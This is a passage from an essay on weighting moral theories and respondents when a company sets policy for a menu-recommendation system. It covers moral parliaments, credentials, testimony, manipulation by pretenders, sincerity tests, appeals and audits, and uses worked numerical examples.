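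Newberry and Ord propose combining the theories in a moral parliament instead, which avoids putting all the scores on one scale. Each theory sends imaginary delegates in proportion to its weight, so the diner's parliament has 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. They bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. That belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the diner picks the option with the most votes, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck. Real politicians would soon notice the deception, but the designer can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. The designer can also stipulate that they vote honestly, which no organiser can do with real respondents.

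The invented scores make it doubtful that this parliament would choose the curry, although Newberry and Ord expect it to because no delegate would strongly object. If the 40 human-welfare delegates held out for the pie and everyone else voted for the curry, the 40 would have an expected score of 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, compared with 1 if they agreed to the curry. A deal on the linguine would give them 2, and it is the favourite of the 30 vertebrate-welfare delegates. The ten delegates who care about clams have the most to lose from that deal, and could probably prevent it only by offering favours on other decisions. A parliament therefore takes some account of how much is at stake for a theory, but a small party may be unable to benefit from this.

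### Credentials and their critics

Under content-based weighting, the organiser should ignore the sincerity and standing of a theory's advocates. The argument for this is that a theory deserves as much weight as the reasons for it justify, and those reasons are the same whoever gives them. If a cage manufacturer who cares nothing for hens points out that they peck one another less in small groups, the claim is no more or less true than if a vet had made it. Weighting theories by their advocates' credentials also gives more influence to the moral views of people who could afford a long education.

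There is also a long tradition of giving some people's opinions more weight than others'. In *Considerations on Representative Government*, Mill held that when two people with a joint interest disagree, the opinion of the wiser or more virtuous one is worth more, and that a constitution treating the two as equal rests on a falsehood. He admitted that nobody can tell which of two individuals is wiser, but thought large groups could be compared. He therefore proposed extra votes for graduates, members of the professions and people in demanding occupations, ranking bankers above tradesmen and foremen above ordinary labourers.

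Mill also rejected wealth as a qualification for extra votes, except as a stopgap, because it depends too much on luck. He required that the privileged class never be able to outvote everyone else, and that the poorest labourer be able to earn the extra votes by passing a voluntary examination. Many scholars have read the scheme as a temporary measure to ease the transition to universal suffrage. *The Place of Plural Voting in Mill's Conception of Representative Government* (2015) argues that he meant it to be permanent, and the text supports that reading, since Mill calls equal voting wrong in principle.

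The philosopher David Estlund raises what he calls the demographic objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Even if education improves people's political judgment, educated people may also share other features that make it worse, and these could cancel the benefit. On the animal panel, graduates might follow an argument better than other members but be much less likely to have worked in a slaughterhouse or struggled to pay for food. An organiser could correct for known differences of class, race or sex by reweighting the graduates. Estlund replies that nobody may have identified some of the distorting features, so nobody could correct for them.

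Estlund's objection also applies to content weighting, which hides who advocates each theory but still requires somebody to choose the assessors. If the company appoints five professors of ethics, their degrees of belief will determine the weights, so the weights will again depend on credentials.

John Rawls suggested a way of choosing judges that avoids some of this. His *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) describes a class of competent moral judges whose shared judgments could be used to test moral principles. These judges need only normal intelligence and ordinary knowledge of the world. They must also be reasonable, which includes looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and allowing for their own prejudices. They need a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict, from direct experience or, failing that, from imagination. Rawls refused to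 define competence by the principles a judge accepts, because it would then be circular to use competent judges' agreement to support those principles. He also rejected definitions based on race, class or membership of an institution, and regarded such definitions as a mark of ideology.

His conditions would serve the company fairly well. He wanted judgments from people who didn't stand to gain from them, which rules out poultry employees as assessors without accusing them of anything. But he also counted a judgment only if the judge felt certain of it and competent judges generally agreed on similar cases. Competent judges probably disagree about how much a hen's suffering matters, so his method might yield no usable judgments on the question the company most wants answered.

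### When the believer is part of the evidence

An advocate's sincerity and standing are irrelevant when an assessor can check the argument, but they matter when the assessor relies on testimony. MacAskill and colleagues treat other people's beliefs as evidence in ethics. They think that if all of someone's intellectual peers accepted an absolute ban on lying after long reflection, that person would have reason to take the ban more seriously. They also count the testimony of Immanuel Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe, on some readings of their work, as a reason to give absolute prohibitions more than a vanishingly small degree of belief.

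Suppose a careful judge accepts a true theory 60 per cent of the time and a false one 40 per cent of the time. An endorsement is then 1.5 times more likely if the theory is true, and ten independent endorsements together are about 58 times more likely. If all ten judges took the view from one teacher, their endorsements may be worth no more than a single one. Insincerity also weakens the evidence. If each judge has a 50 per cent chance of being a pretender who would endorse the theory whether or not it is true, one endorsement is only 1.14 times more likely if the theory is true (0.8/0.7), and all ten together are about 3.8 times more likely.

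An assessor who has already read the arguments for a theory should add less weight for the people those arguments convinced, because otherwise the same reasons count twice. But their agreement is still evidence about whether the assessor has judged the arguments correctly, much as having a second person add up a bill helps check the total. A rule that removes all information about who agrees discards this evidence. Such a rule is easier to defend when the organiser can't tell independent judges from a campaign, as on an open web form.

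First-hand experience is harder to replace. *The Disability Paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) reported that 54 per cent of interviewees with serious and persistent disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. *Physicians' Perceptions of People with Disability and Their Health Care* (Iezzoni and colleagues, 2021) found that 82 per cent of 714 American doctors thought people with significant disabilities had a worse quality of life than other people. The studies used different questions, so the figures don't prove the doctors wrong, but they show that a panel on assisted dying could badly misjudge disabled people's quality of life if it relied on what well-credentialed outsiders imagine.

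The statement "life with paralysis can be good" is stronger evidence when it comes from somebody who is paralysed. If an editor removes all information about who wrote it, assessors who have never been paralysed will compare it with their own guesses. The organiser could instead hide names, titles and employers but state any experience that the testimony depends on, such as "has used a wheelchair for ten years". Such experience is a narrow kind of credential, and poor people have it at least as often as rich people.

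Testimony counts as evidence only if the witness is sincere. Someone who falsely claims to have spent ten years in a wheelchair, or who is paralysed but lies about how it feels, misleads the assessors. A dishonest advocate can't mislead them in the same way if they can check the argument. Under content weighting, sincerity therefore matters only for witnesses. The default trust defended earlier suits witnesses well, because requiring disabled people to prove they are telling the truth about their own lives would repeat the worst features of a sincerity test.

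### People who are owed a say

Content weighting could also wrong the people a decision affects, even if it gives the right answer. If respondents have a say because the decision affects them, their claim doesn't depend on how well they argue. A farm worker who writes only "I'd lose my job" has told the assessors almost nothing about what hens are owed, and pure content weighting gives him no influence on that question.

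Estlund makes the general point that knowing better doesn't by itself give someone authority over others. A defender of content weighting could answer that a headcount also imposes one group's morality on another, so somebody will always live under rules they reject. But the outvoted minority at least took part on equal terms, unlike the farm worker whose theory the assessors marked down.

The objection has less force for the part of the question about the hens, because a headcount of humans doesn't include them. Content weighting can give weight to a theory that counts hens' suffering even if nobody on the panel professes it or profits from it. An organiser could use this strength without giving the assessors the final decision, by publishing their weights and reasons to inform a panel vote. However, the vote would bring back the incentive to lie.

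### What hiding names changes

Academic journals and conferences have tested the first step of the procedure, removing the author's name. *Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at a computer-science conference that accepted about 16 per cent of its submissions. Four reviewers read each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations.

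The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were 1.63 times as high among reviewers who saw the authors' names as among those who didn't. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from top companies. Multiplying the odds by 2.10 would raise a 30 per cent chance of recommendation to 47 per cent.

The effect was larger still in *Nobel and Novice* (2022), by Huber and colleagues, who invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper. A Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate had written it together. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the associate's name.

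These experiments show that names change reviewers' verdicts, but not that anonymous verdicts are more accurate, because nobody knows the correct verdict on each paper. A reviewer who can't rerun a paper's calculations might reasonably trust a careful laureate more. That reason is weaker for a moral argument, whose premises and steps are all on the page, so the case for hiding names is stronger in ethics than in finance.

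A moral theory is harder to make anonymous than a research paper. Claire Le Goues and colleagues found in 2018 that at three computer-science conferences with anonymous submissions, 74 to 90 per cent of reviews contained no correct guess at an author. But an assessor who reads that all animals have equal moral claims will think of activists, and one who reads that life is sacred will think of churches, whatever names an editor deletes. Such associations matter in politics. In experiments reported in the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003), students judged welfare policies mainly by which party they were told supported them, and the policies' content made little difference. Removing a party's name from a proposal would help only if readers couldn't guess it.

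### Splitting theories and inflating stakes

A determined group can manipulate content weights without lying about its beliefs, for example by dividing a theory into variants. This works best against a company that follows only the theory with the most weight. MacAskill and colleagues describe someone who gives 60 per cent of her belief to a form of utilitarianism and 40 per cent to a rival theory. She then learns that the utilitarian theory comes in two slightly different versions and gives each 30 per cent. The rival now has the most weight, although she has found no new reason to believe it.

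Whoever draws up the list could therefore defeat a popular theory by splitting it. Splitting doesn't affect the result under expected choiceworthiness, or in a moral parliament, whose delegates vote as individuals, as long as the variants share the original 60 per cent. But the assessors may not keep the total fixed. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people who divide probability among a list of possibilities tend towards giving each an equal share. If assessors did this completely, each of the diner's four theories would get 25 per cent. An animal charity that persuaded the editor to list the all-animals theory in three versions would raise its total to 50 per cent. The assessors could reduce the effect by dividing their belief first among broad families of theories and then among the versions within each family. They would still have to agree on what counts as a family, just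 as an organiser who guarantees each theory a minimum weight has to decide what counts as a theory.

Claiming enormous stakes is a more direct way to exploit expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a man who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure that he should, and has 1 per cent belief in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Multiplying infinity by 1 per cent still gives infinity, so the theory he hardly believes determines the result. But he should also have a little belief in a theory on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and the calculation then gives no answer.

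Even a claim of finite stakes can swing a decision. An advocate could submit a second version of the all-animals theory that is identical except that everything matters a thousand times as much. If the assessors moved 1 of the original theory's 10 percentage points to this version, it would contribute 0.01 × (−15,000) = −150 to the linguine's score, far more than the other theories combined. MacAskill and colleagues accept that such an amplified version is a distinct theory, and say that people should judge it much as they judge any other, by intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. The assessors would need to give it a very small weight to keep it from dominating.

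For theories whose stakes can't be compared, the book proposes variance voting, which rescales each theory so that every theory's scores are equally spread out. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by a thousand therefore can't inflate its influence. The drawback is that rescaling also treats a human's slightly less enjoyable dinner as comparable to the suffering of the clams. MacAskill and colleagues would measure the spread over a wide range of decisions, but the problem appears even if the diner measures it over just these three dishes. The linguine then wins with 0.28, against −0.03 for the curry and −0.25 for the pie.

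Inflating a theory's stakes doesn't gain it delegates in a moral parliament, because their number depends only on the weight the assessors give the theory. Newberry and Ord mention a theory on which killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Under expected choiceworthiness, this theory could determine how someone lives even if they thought it very unlikely to be true, while in a parliament it would get perhaps one delegate. However, a parliament's majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the choice may depend on which pair comes up for a vote. Newberry and Ord suggest that any method that avoids domination by extreme theories will probably either have this defect or be too timid about very large stakes.

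None of these rules can distinguish a campaigner who exaggerates from someone who sincerely believes a vast wrong is taking place. Every limit on stakes reduces the influence of both, and some past moral reformers made claims about the stakes that their contemporaries found absurd.

### Paying for better arguments

The procedure requires each theory's best arguments, and producing good arguments costs money. Suppose the persuasiveness of independent attempts to defend a theory follows a bell curve. A charity that can afford only one attempt will, on average, submit a case of average persuasiveness. A trade association that pays ten philosophers and submits the best result will, on average, submit one about 1.5 standard deviations more persuasive. With a hundred attempts, the advantage rises to about 2.5. The assessors would therefore see a stronger case for the association's theory even if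 the underlying reasons were equally good. They would also be more likely to miss objections that no one had been paid to find.

This manipulation differs from the poultry employees' zeros because every argument might be valid and nobody has to profess a view. Ignoring who sent the arguments makes the problem worse, since an assessor who knew that one trade association had paid for all ten papers would allow for the search that produced them. The editor could reveal the funding after the assessors have given their first answers, or the company could pay one team to write the best case for every theory. The team may caricature views it doesn't share, so it should ask people who hold each theory whether they recognise their view in what it has written. The company would then need to know who really holds each theory.

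Language models have made persuasive moral prose easy to produce. *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column by a well-known philosopher. A charity with little money can therefore now make a competent moral case. However, the ratings measure how good the advice seemed, and an assessor who rewards fluent prose will give more weight to whichever theory has the more polished defence.

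### Assessors' own biases

An assessor must judge how plausible a theory is, and unfamiliar theories tend to seem implausible. MacAskill and colleagues list influences that can distort a person's moral views, including self-interest, upbringing, religion, peers and attachment to the status quo. They add that people usually can't see these biases in themselves, and adjust too little even when someone points them out. Under content weighting, nobody judges the honesty of the panellist who cares about insects, but an assessor who finds her theory bizarre can give it a weight of 2 per cent, which has much the same effect as excluding her.

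Giving a theory a weight of 2 per cent means claiming 98 per cent confidence that it is false. In the experiments on factual questions that MacAskill and colleagues cite, people who were 98 per cent sure were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Nobody can score moral judgments this way, but there is little reason to think that people are better calibrated about ethics. A very low weight should therefore require a specific objection to the theory, beyond the claim that nobody believes it.

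Expert assessors may not help much. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave professional philosophers and other people the same moral dilemmas in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' judgments at least as much as everyone else's, and it also influenced which general principles they later endorsed. The company could vary the order in which assessors read the theories so that these effects roughly cancel, but that wouldn't remove a bias that all the assessors share.

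The company might ask several language models to set the weights, since a model could read the whole file in seconds. It would need to remove the names for models as much as for people. In *Source Framing Triggers Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on social, political and health topics. The models agreed closely with one another when they were given no source. When the researchers attributed a statement to a Chinese person, all four models gave it lower scores on average, including the one built by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

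Models also have biases that editing cannot remove. *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Where following a moral rule conflicted with producing the best outcome, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a follow-up, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A company that asked "Should the system stop recommending chicken?" might get the opposite advice from one that asked "Should the system go on recommending chicken?"

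*MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning with 1,000 scenarios and more than 23,000 scoring criteria from experts, found that models favoured particular theories, such as Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics. It suggests that this may be a side effect of training. A model's training text probably discusses these theories most, so a theory of insect welfare could start at a disadvantage because few authors have defended it, whatever its merits.

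Agreement among models is also weak evidence, because they learn from overlapping text and so their judgments are not independent. Newer models may behave differently, so the company would have to test the ones it planned to use. It could put each question in both wordings, change the order of the theories and attach false names to some of the arguments. Any weight that changed as a result would depend on something other than the reasons.

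## The three safeguards compared on one worked example

Suppose the company behind the menu system convenes a larger panel to decide how the system should treat farmed insects. On this panel, 850 members sincerely hold view A, that an insect's suffering matters far less than a mammal's, and 100 sincerely hold view B, that it matters equally. The company will give each view influence in proportion to its share of the panel, so B should get 100/950, or 10.5 per cent, of the influence.

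Some other members claim to hold B but don't. They work for a fishmeal producer, which would sell more if the system stopped recommending insect-based feed. The company doesn't know whether there are 5 of them, 50 or 500.

The aggregator could run an ordinary sincerity test and either exclude everyone flagged or halve their weight. It could instead presume that people are sincere and exclude them only on strong evidence, such as a message admitting the pretence. All the rates below are invented.

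| Group | Flagged by the ordinary test | Flagged on strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pretenders | 80% | 30% |
| Sincere A-holders | 5% | 0.5% |
| Sincere B-holders | 20% | 2% |

With 50 pretenders, excluding everyone flagged by the ordinary test removes 5 per cent of the 850 A-holders, leaving 807.5 on average. It also removes 20 of the 100 sincere B-holders and 40 of the 50 pretenders, leaving 80 + 10 = 90 people who profess B. B's share is therefore 90/(807.5 + 90), or 10.0 per cent. If flagged people keep half their weight instead, A has 828.75 units of weight and B has 90 + 30 = 120, so B's share is 12.6 per cent.

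| Rule | B's share with 5 pretenders | With 50 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 11.0% | 15.0% | 41.4% |
| Exclude everyone flagged | 9.1% | 10.0% | 18.2% |
| Exclude on strong evidence only | 10.7% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Ordinary test, half-weight floor | 10.1% | 12.6% | 32.0% |

### Errors that cancel

With five pretenders, the strong-evidence rule misses B's true share by 0.2 percentage points and exclusion misses it by 1.4. The strong-evidence rule stays closer than exclusion until there are about 19 pretenders. With 500, it is much further off than exclusion because it admits 350 of them, while exclusion admits 100.

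With 50 pretenders, exclusion comes within half a point of the truth only because its errors offset each other. It leaves ten pretenders in the count and rejects 20 sincere B-holders, a third of all the B-professors it rejects. The company would see an accurate total and no sign of either error.

The strong-evidence rule is exactly right when about 2 people are pretending, the half-weight floor when 12 or 13 are, and exclusion when 75 are. The floor is the most accurate rule from about 7 pretenders to 28, and exclusion is the most accurate above that. The company can't choose a rule for its accuracy, because it doesn't have even a rough idea of how many people are pretending.

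The number of pretenders also determines how likely a flagged person is to be pretending. Someone who professes B and fails the ordinary test is 17 per cent likely to be pretending if there are five pretenders, 67 per cent if there are 50 and 95 per cent if there are 500. A company that required 80 per cent certainty, as in the earlier cost calculation, could act on a flag alone only if at least 100 people were pretending.

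The average weight of sincere members doesn't depend on the number of pretenders.

| Rule | Average weight of A-holders | Average weight of sincere B-holders |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 | 1 |
| Exclude everyone flagged | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Exclude on strong evidence only | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary test, half-weight floor | 0.975 | 0.90 |

On average, a sincere B-holder has 16 per cent less weight than an A-holder under exclusion, 8 per cent less under the floor and 1.5 per cent less under the strong-evidence rule. These gaps matter most if the reason members have a say is that the decision affects them.

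### How many pretenders to expect

At least one real consultation has had a higher proportion of false responses than the last column. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) describes research on a 2023 British government consultation, in which officials classified 90,835 of 118,756 responses as fraudulent. Of the remaining respondents, 79.6 per cent supported restrictions on disposable vapes. If everyone answered that question, counting the fraudulent responses would have cut apparent support to about 19 per cent. The researchers couldn't establish who organised the fraudulent responses.

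Officials had unusually good evidence. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*, the responses arrived in rapid succession from a small cluster of internet addresses, with heavily duplicated wording. That evidence concerns how the responses were produced, so officials didn't need to judge whether anyone's opinion sounded sincere. But duplicated wording will probably become less useful as evidence. The Los Angeles Times reported that the company behind the Californian gas-heater campaign advertises AI help with writing custom letters to replace repetitive form letters.

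An earlier dispute over vaping shows how such labels can also be applied to real people. In 2019 an American non-profit, the Public Good Projects, concluded that bots had probably written nearly 80 per cent of 1.3 million tweets about e-cigarettes and tobacco. A draft of its report listed five accounts as examples. In the BuzzFeed News article *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*, a graduate student and vaping advocate said that at least four belonged to people she knew or had met. The non-profit replied that it had been looking for automation, which real people also use. Someone who automatically reposts messages about vaping may still sincerely agree with them.

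Even a few careless or joking respondents can distort survey results about rare groups. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) cites an American study of adolescents in which 253 people reported having used an artificial limb for more than a year. Interviewers who later met them confirmed only two of these reports. (Several of the paper's authors work for CloudResearch, which sells survey screening.) *Fraudulent Online Survey Respondents May Disproportionately Threaten Validity of Research* (Gordon, Fujinaga-Gordon and Sherwin, 2024) reports that fraudulent responses heavily outnumbered genuine ones in its own online survey of a small population.

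Joking is much less common in some surveys. Teufl, Teutsch and Winkler (2025), in *Gender identity and sexual orientation in Austrian adolescents*, found only 82 mocking answers among 9,295 adolescents. But only about 75 adolescents identified with a gender other than female or male, so the mocking answers could have outnumbered theirs if the jokes had been harder to recognise.

### If the test were less biased

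The ranking depends heavily on the assumption that the ordinary test flags 20 per cent of sincere B-holders. The next table changes only that figure.

| Sincere B-holders flagged | B's share after exclusion, with 50 pretenders | Strong-evidence rule is closer than exclusion until about |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11.5% | 3 pretenders |
| 10% | 11.0% | 7 |
| 20% | 10.0% | 19 |
| 50% | 6.9% | 56 |

If the test treats both groups alike, the strong-evidence rule has almost no advantage in accuracy. Exclusion is more accurate when there are four or more pretenders, and with fewer than four the two rules differ by at most 0.15 points. If the test flags half of the sincere B-holders, the strong-evidence rule is still the better choice with 50 pretenders.

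In the first row, with 50 pretenders, the unbiased test misses the truth by a full point, twice as much as the test that flags 20 per cent of sincere B-holders. The biased test comes closer only because the extra sincere B-holders it rejects offset pretenders it misses. A company that tuned its test to reproduce a known total could therefore make the test more unfair.

Researchers who study dishonest answers in surveys of young people face a similar choice of cut-off. *Assessing the self-reported honesty threshold in adolescent epidemiological research* warns that removing respondents suspected of dishonesty can leave too few members of a small group to analyse, and advises using a sensitivity analysis to choose the threshold. The company could likewise publish B's share under all four rules. But it should decide which rule it will use before it sees the answers, because otherwise someone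 who preferred 10.0 per cent to 15.0 per cent, or the reverse, could choose the rule that produces it.

### A presumption with identity checks

The strong-evidence rule fails when there are hundreds of pretenders, but an identity check may find far fewer people than accounts. If 20 fishmeal employees run 25 accounts each, limiting each employee to one account cuts the 500 pretenders to 20, and the rule then gives B 11.7 per cent instead of 34.6. The check makes no difference if the 500 accounts belong to 500 separate employees.

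The check may also reject honest people who lack documents. If it rejects 3 per cent of A-holders and 10 per cent of sincere B-holders, B's share falls to 11.1 per cent. That is closer to B's true share, but only because the check excludes ten sincere B-holders before anyone considers whether they are sincere.

A lighter check excludes fewer people but provides weaker evidence. New Mexico's environment department was collecting comments on air-quality permits for a data centre when residents complained that letters of support had been submitted under their names. According to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026), the department had received reports of about 42 possibly fraudulent comments among more than 17,500. It began emailing commenters so they could confirm or disown the comments under their names.

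Two months later, the state's attorney general found problems with a "substantial share" of the comments (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments raise concerns*). Complaints are a poor guide to how many comments were fabricated, since most people never learn that someone has used their name. A confirmation email helps only if it reaches the person named in the comment. Forgers who enter a neighbour's name with their own email address can confirm the comment themselves.

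A stronger check can make strong evidence harder to find. *Personhood Credentials* proposes that each issuer give a person only one credential, which the person could use under a different pseudonym at each service without even the issuer being able to trace their activity. This protects a B-holder who doesn't want her employer to know her views, but it also keeps the company from discovering that a respondent works for the fishmeal producer. The company would have to accept credentials from only one issuer, or someone with credentials from three issuers could join three times. The producer's employees could also borrow other people's credentials, so the proposal includes expiry dates or regular re-authentication.

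### A floor with a median

Unlike a floor, a median stops people from exaggerating, but an ordinary median would give B nothing here. If each member writes down the share B should get, with A-holders writing 0 per cent and B-holders writing 100 per cent, the median is 0 whatever weight flagged members keep.

Adding "phantom" votes solves this. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) studies rules that take the median of the real votes and a set of phantom votes, which the organiser fixes in advance. With 950 honest members, the company could add 951 phantoms spaced evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The median of the 1,901 votes is the 951st in ascending order. The 850 zeros come first, so the median is the 101st phantom, which is 100/950, or 10.5 per cent. B gets exactly its share, and a member who wants it to have 30 per cent can't raise the result by writing 100.

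If the phantoms' total weight equals that of the real votes, the half-weight floor also works as before and gives B 12.6 per cent with 50 pretenders. The combination therefore protects flagged members and removes the reward for exaggeration. It does nothing about the fishmeal employees, who want B to have as much influence as possible and already write 100. As with random dictatorship, the flags must not depend on the answers.

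With three or more views, separate medians may not add up to 100 per cent. The 2019 paper's "moving phantoms" shift together until the medians do. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) notes that these rules are strategyproof only if each person judges a result by adding up the gaps between the share they want for each view and the share it gets. Someone who cares far more about the insects' share than about the others may gain by misreporting. In practice, people may not look for such opportunities. The paper cites an experiment in which participants often answered sincerely under a rule that rewarded lying.

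### Content weights with a guaranteed hearing

Content weighting has no row in the results table because it isn't meant to estimate the share of members who sincerely hold a view. If assessors gave B a weight of 25 per cent, that weight would be the same with 5 pretenders as with 500. It would be 14.5 points above B's share of the sincere members, but the gap isn't an error, because the assessors are estimating how strong the case for B is, and B could be right even if only one person believed it. Scoring their answer would require knowing how much insects' suffering matters.

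The company could combine content weights with a guaranteed hearing, in which any respondent may submit an argument or describe an experience and the assessors must reply in writing. This gives affected people some part in the decision. It also gives some protection against the assessors' biases, because respondents can point out arguments the assessors have missed. But a hearing gives respondents no vote, so the assessors may answer a respondent and still give his view no weight.

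People can also flood a hearing with submissions. Reading 118,756 submissions at five minutes each would take about 9,900 hours, or nearly six years of one person's working time. Staff could group identical arguments and answer each argument once, so that 90,000 copies would take little more time than one. That works less well if every copy is worded differently, and careless grouping would miss a submission that differs from the rest in one important sentence.

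### Appeals

An appeal can reverse some wrongful exclusions without weakening the original test. In the exclusion case with 50 pretenders, we assume that half of all rejected members appeal. If 80 per cent of the sincere appellants succeed and 20 per cent of the pretenders do, 25 sincere members and four pretenders return on average. B's share rises from 10.0 to 11.0 per cent, which is no closer to the true share, but the 25 sincere members regain their say.

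That benefit depends on who appeals. The fishmeal producer can give its employees time to appeal and help with the forms, while a sincere member with two jobs may not appeal at all. The appeal body may also be inconsistent.

During the Second World War, British conscientious objectors imprisoned for refusing an army medical examination could appeal to a tribunal that sat in several divisions. According to Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, the tribunal changed the earlier order in 414 of 672 cases up to June 1942. Two divisions in southern England did so at very different rates, one in 127 of 151 cases (84 per cent) and the other in 86 of 175 (49 per cent). The minister, Ernest Bevin, declined to speculate about the reasons. The two divisions may have received different kinds of case, but regional differences in conscience are unlikely to explain the gap, since both divisions were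 in southern England.

A High Court judge chaired these appeals, according to The Men Who Said No's *World war 2*, but this evidently didn't ensure uniformity. Hansard (1951) records that the tribunal had dismissed 1,743 of 2,760 appeals in Scotland since 1939 and did not have to state its grounds. One MP claimed that it had rejected a man for being a Scottish Nationalist, and the minister answering him couldn't say whether the figures included the case. An insect panel should give written reasons, so that a rejected member can at least see whether the panel objected to her honesty or to her opinion.

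European internet users have had a right to challenge platforms' moderation decisions since the Digital Services Act took effect. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act* (2026) says that platforms reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. In the first half of 2025, independent settlement bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. People are more likely to appeal against decisions they think are wrong, so neither figure measures the error rate of moderation as a whole.

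An overturned decision may not have been a mistake. Courthouse News reported that Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received enough evidence to fully assess fewer than 150 account suspensions. It ruled for users by default in more than 7,000 cases because the platforms hadn't supplied the material it asked for.

Such defaults apply the presumption of sincerity to appeals, since the side that excluded someone loses if it produces no evidence. They protect members from an organiser who rejects people and then ignores their complaints, but they also give pretenders a reason to appeal in bulk. Suppose exclusion removed 400 of 500 pretenders and all 400 appealed. If the staff had time to answer only 100, the other 300 would return by default, and B's share would rise from 18.2 to 37.3 per cent even if nobody else appealed. The company could avoid this by giving staff more time when appeals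 surge, but sincere members would then wait longer for a decision.

### Audits by group

An appeal helps individuals who complain, while an audit can reveal that a test wrongly rejects one group more often than another. Amsterdam audited a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* examined the results. Among applicants who did not need investigating, the model's first version flagged 44 per cent of those without Dutch citizenship and 26 per cent of Dutch citizens.

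Among the people it flagged, however, the Dutch were more likely to be innocent (40 per cent against 33). Which group fared worse therefore depended on the measure, and the same is true of the insect panel. The ordinary test flags sincere B-holders four times as often as A-holders. But with 50 pretenders, only a third of the flagged people who profess B are sincere, while all of those who profess A are, because nobody is pretending to hold A. When the share of pretenders differs between groups, an imperfect test generally can't produce equal rates on both measures.

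The company should use the first measure, because a sincere member wants to know her own chance of being wrongly excluded. She has no reason to accept a higher chance just because other people are pretending to agree with her.

Amsterdam reweighted the model's training data, and in tests most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. When the city used the model on new applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and Dutch applicants and women were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The city shelved the project that November. One clean audit is therefore weak evidence about how a test will perform later, or about groups nobody thought to check.

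The city could at least have investigators re-examine flagged applications, but no investigator can establish in the same way whether someone sincerely believes that insects matter as much as mammals. The company could instead try its test on people who stated their views in an earlier survey, when they had nothing to gain, but few of them would hold B. If it found 20 who did and the test flagged four, the true rate at which the test wrongly flags sincere holders of B could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent. The company couldn't tell from this audit whether its test was almost fair or very unfair.

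Even an accurate audit can lead to a bad fix. The company could equalise the two rates by flagging 20 per cent of A-holders as well, which would raise the number of sincere people it excludes from about 62 to 190. It should publish both rates as well as the gap, and close the gap by rejecting fewer B-holders.
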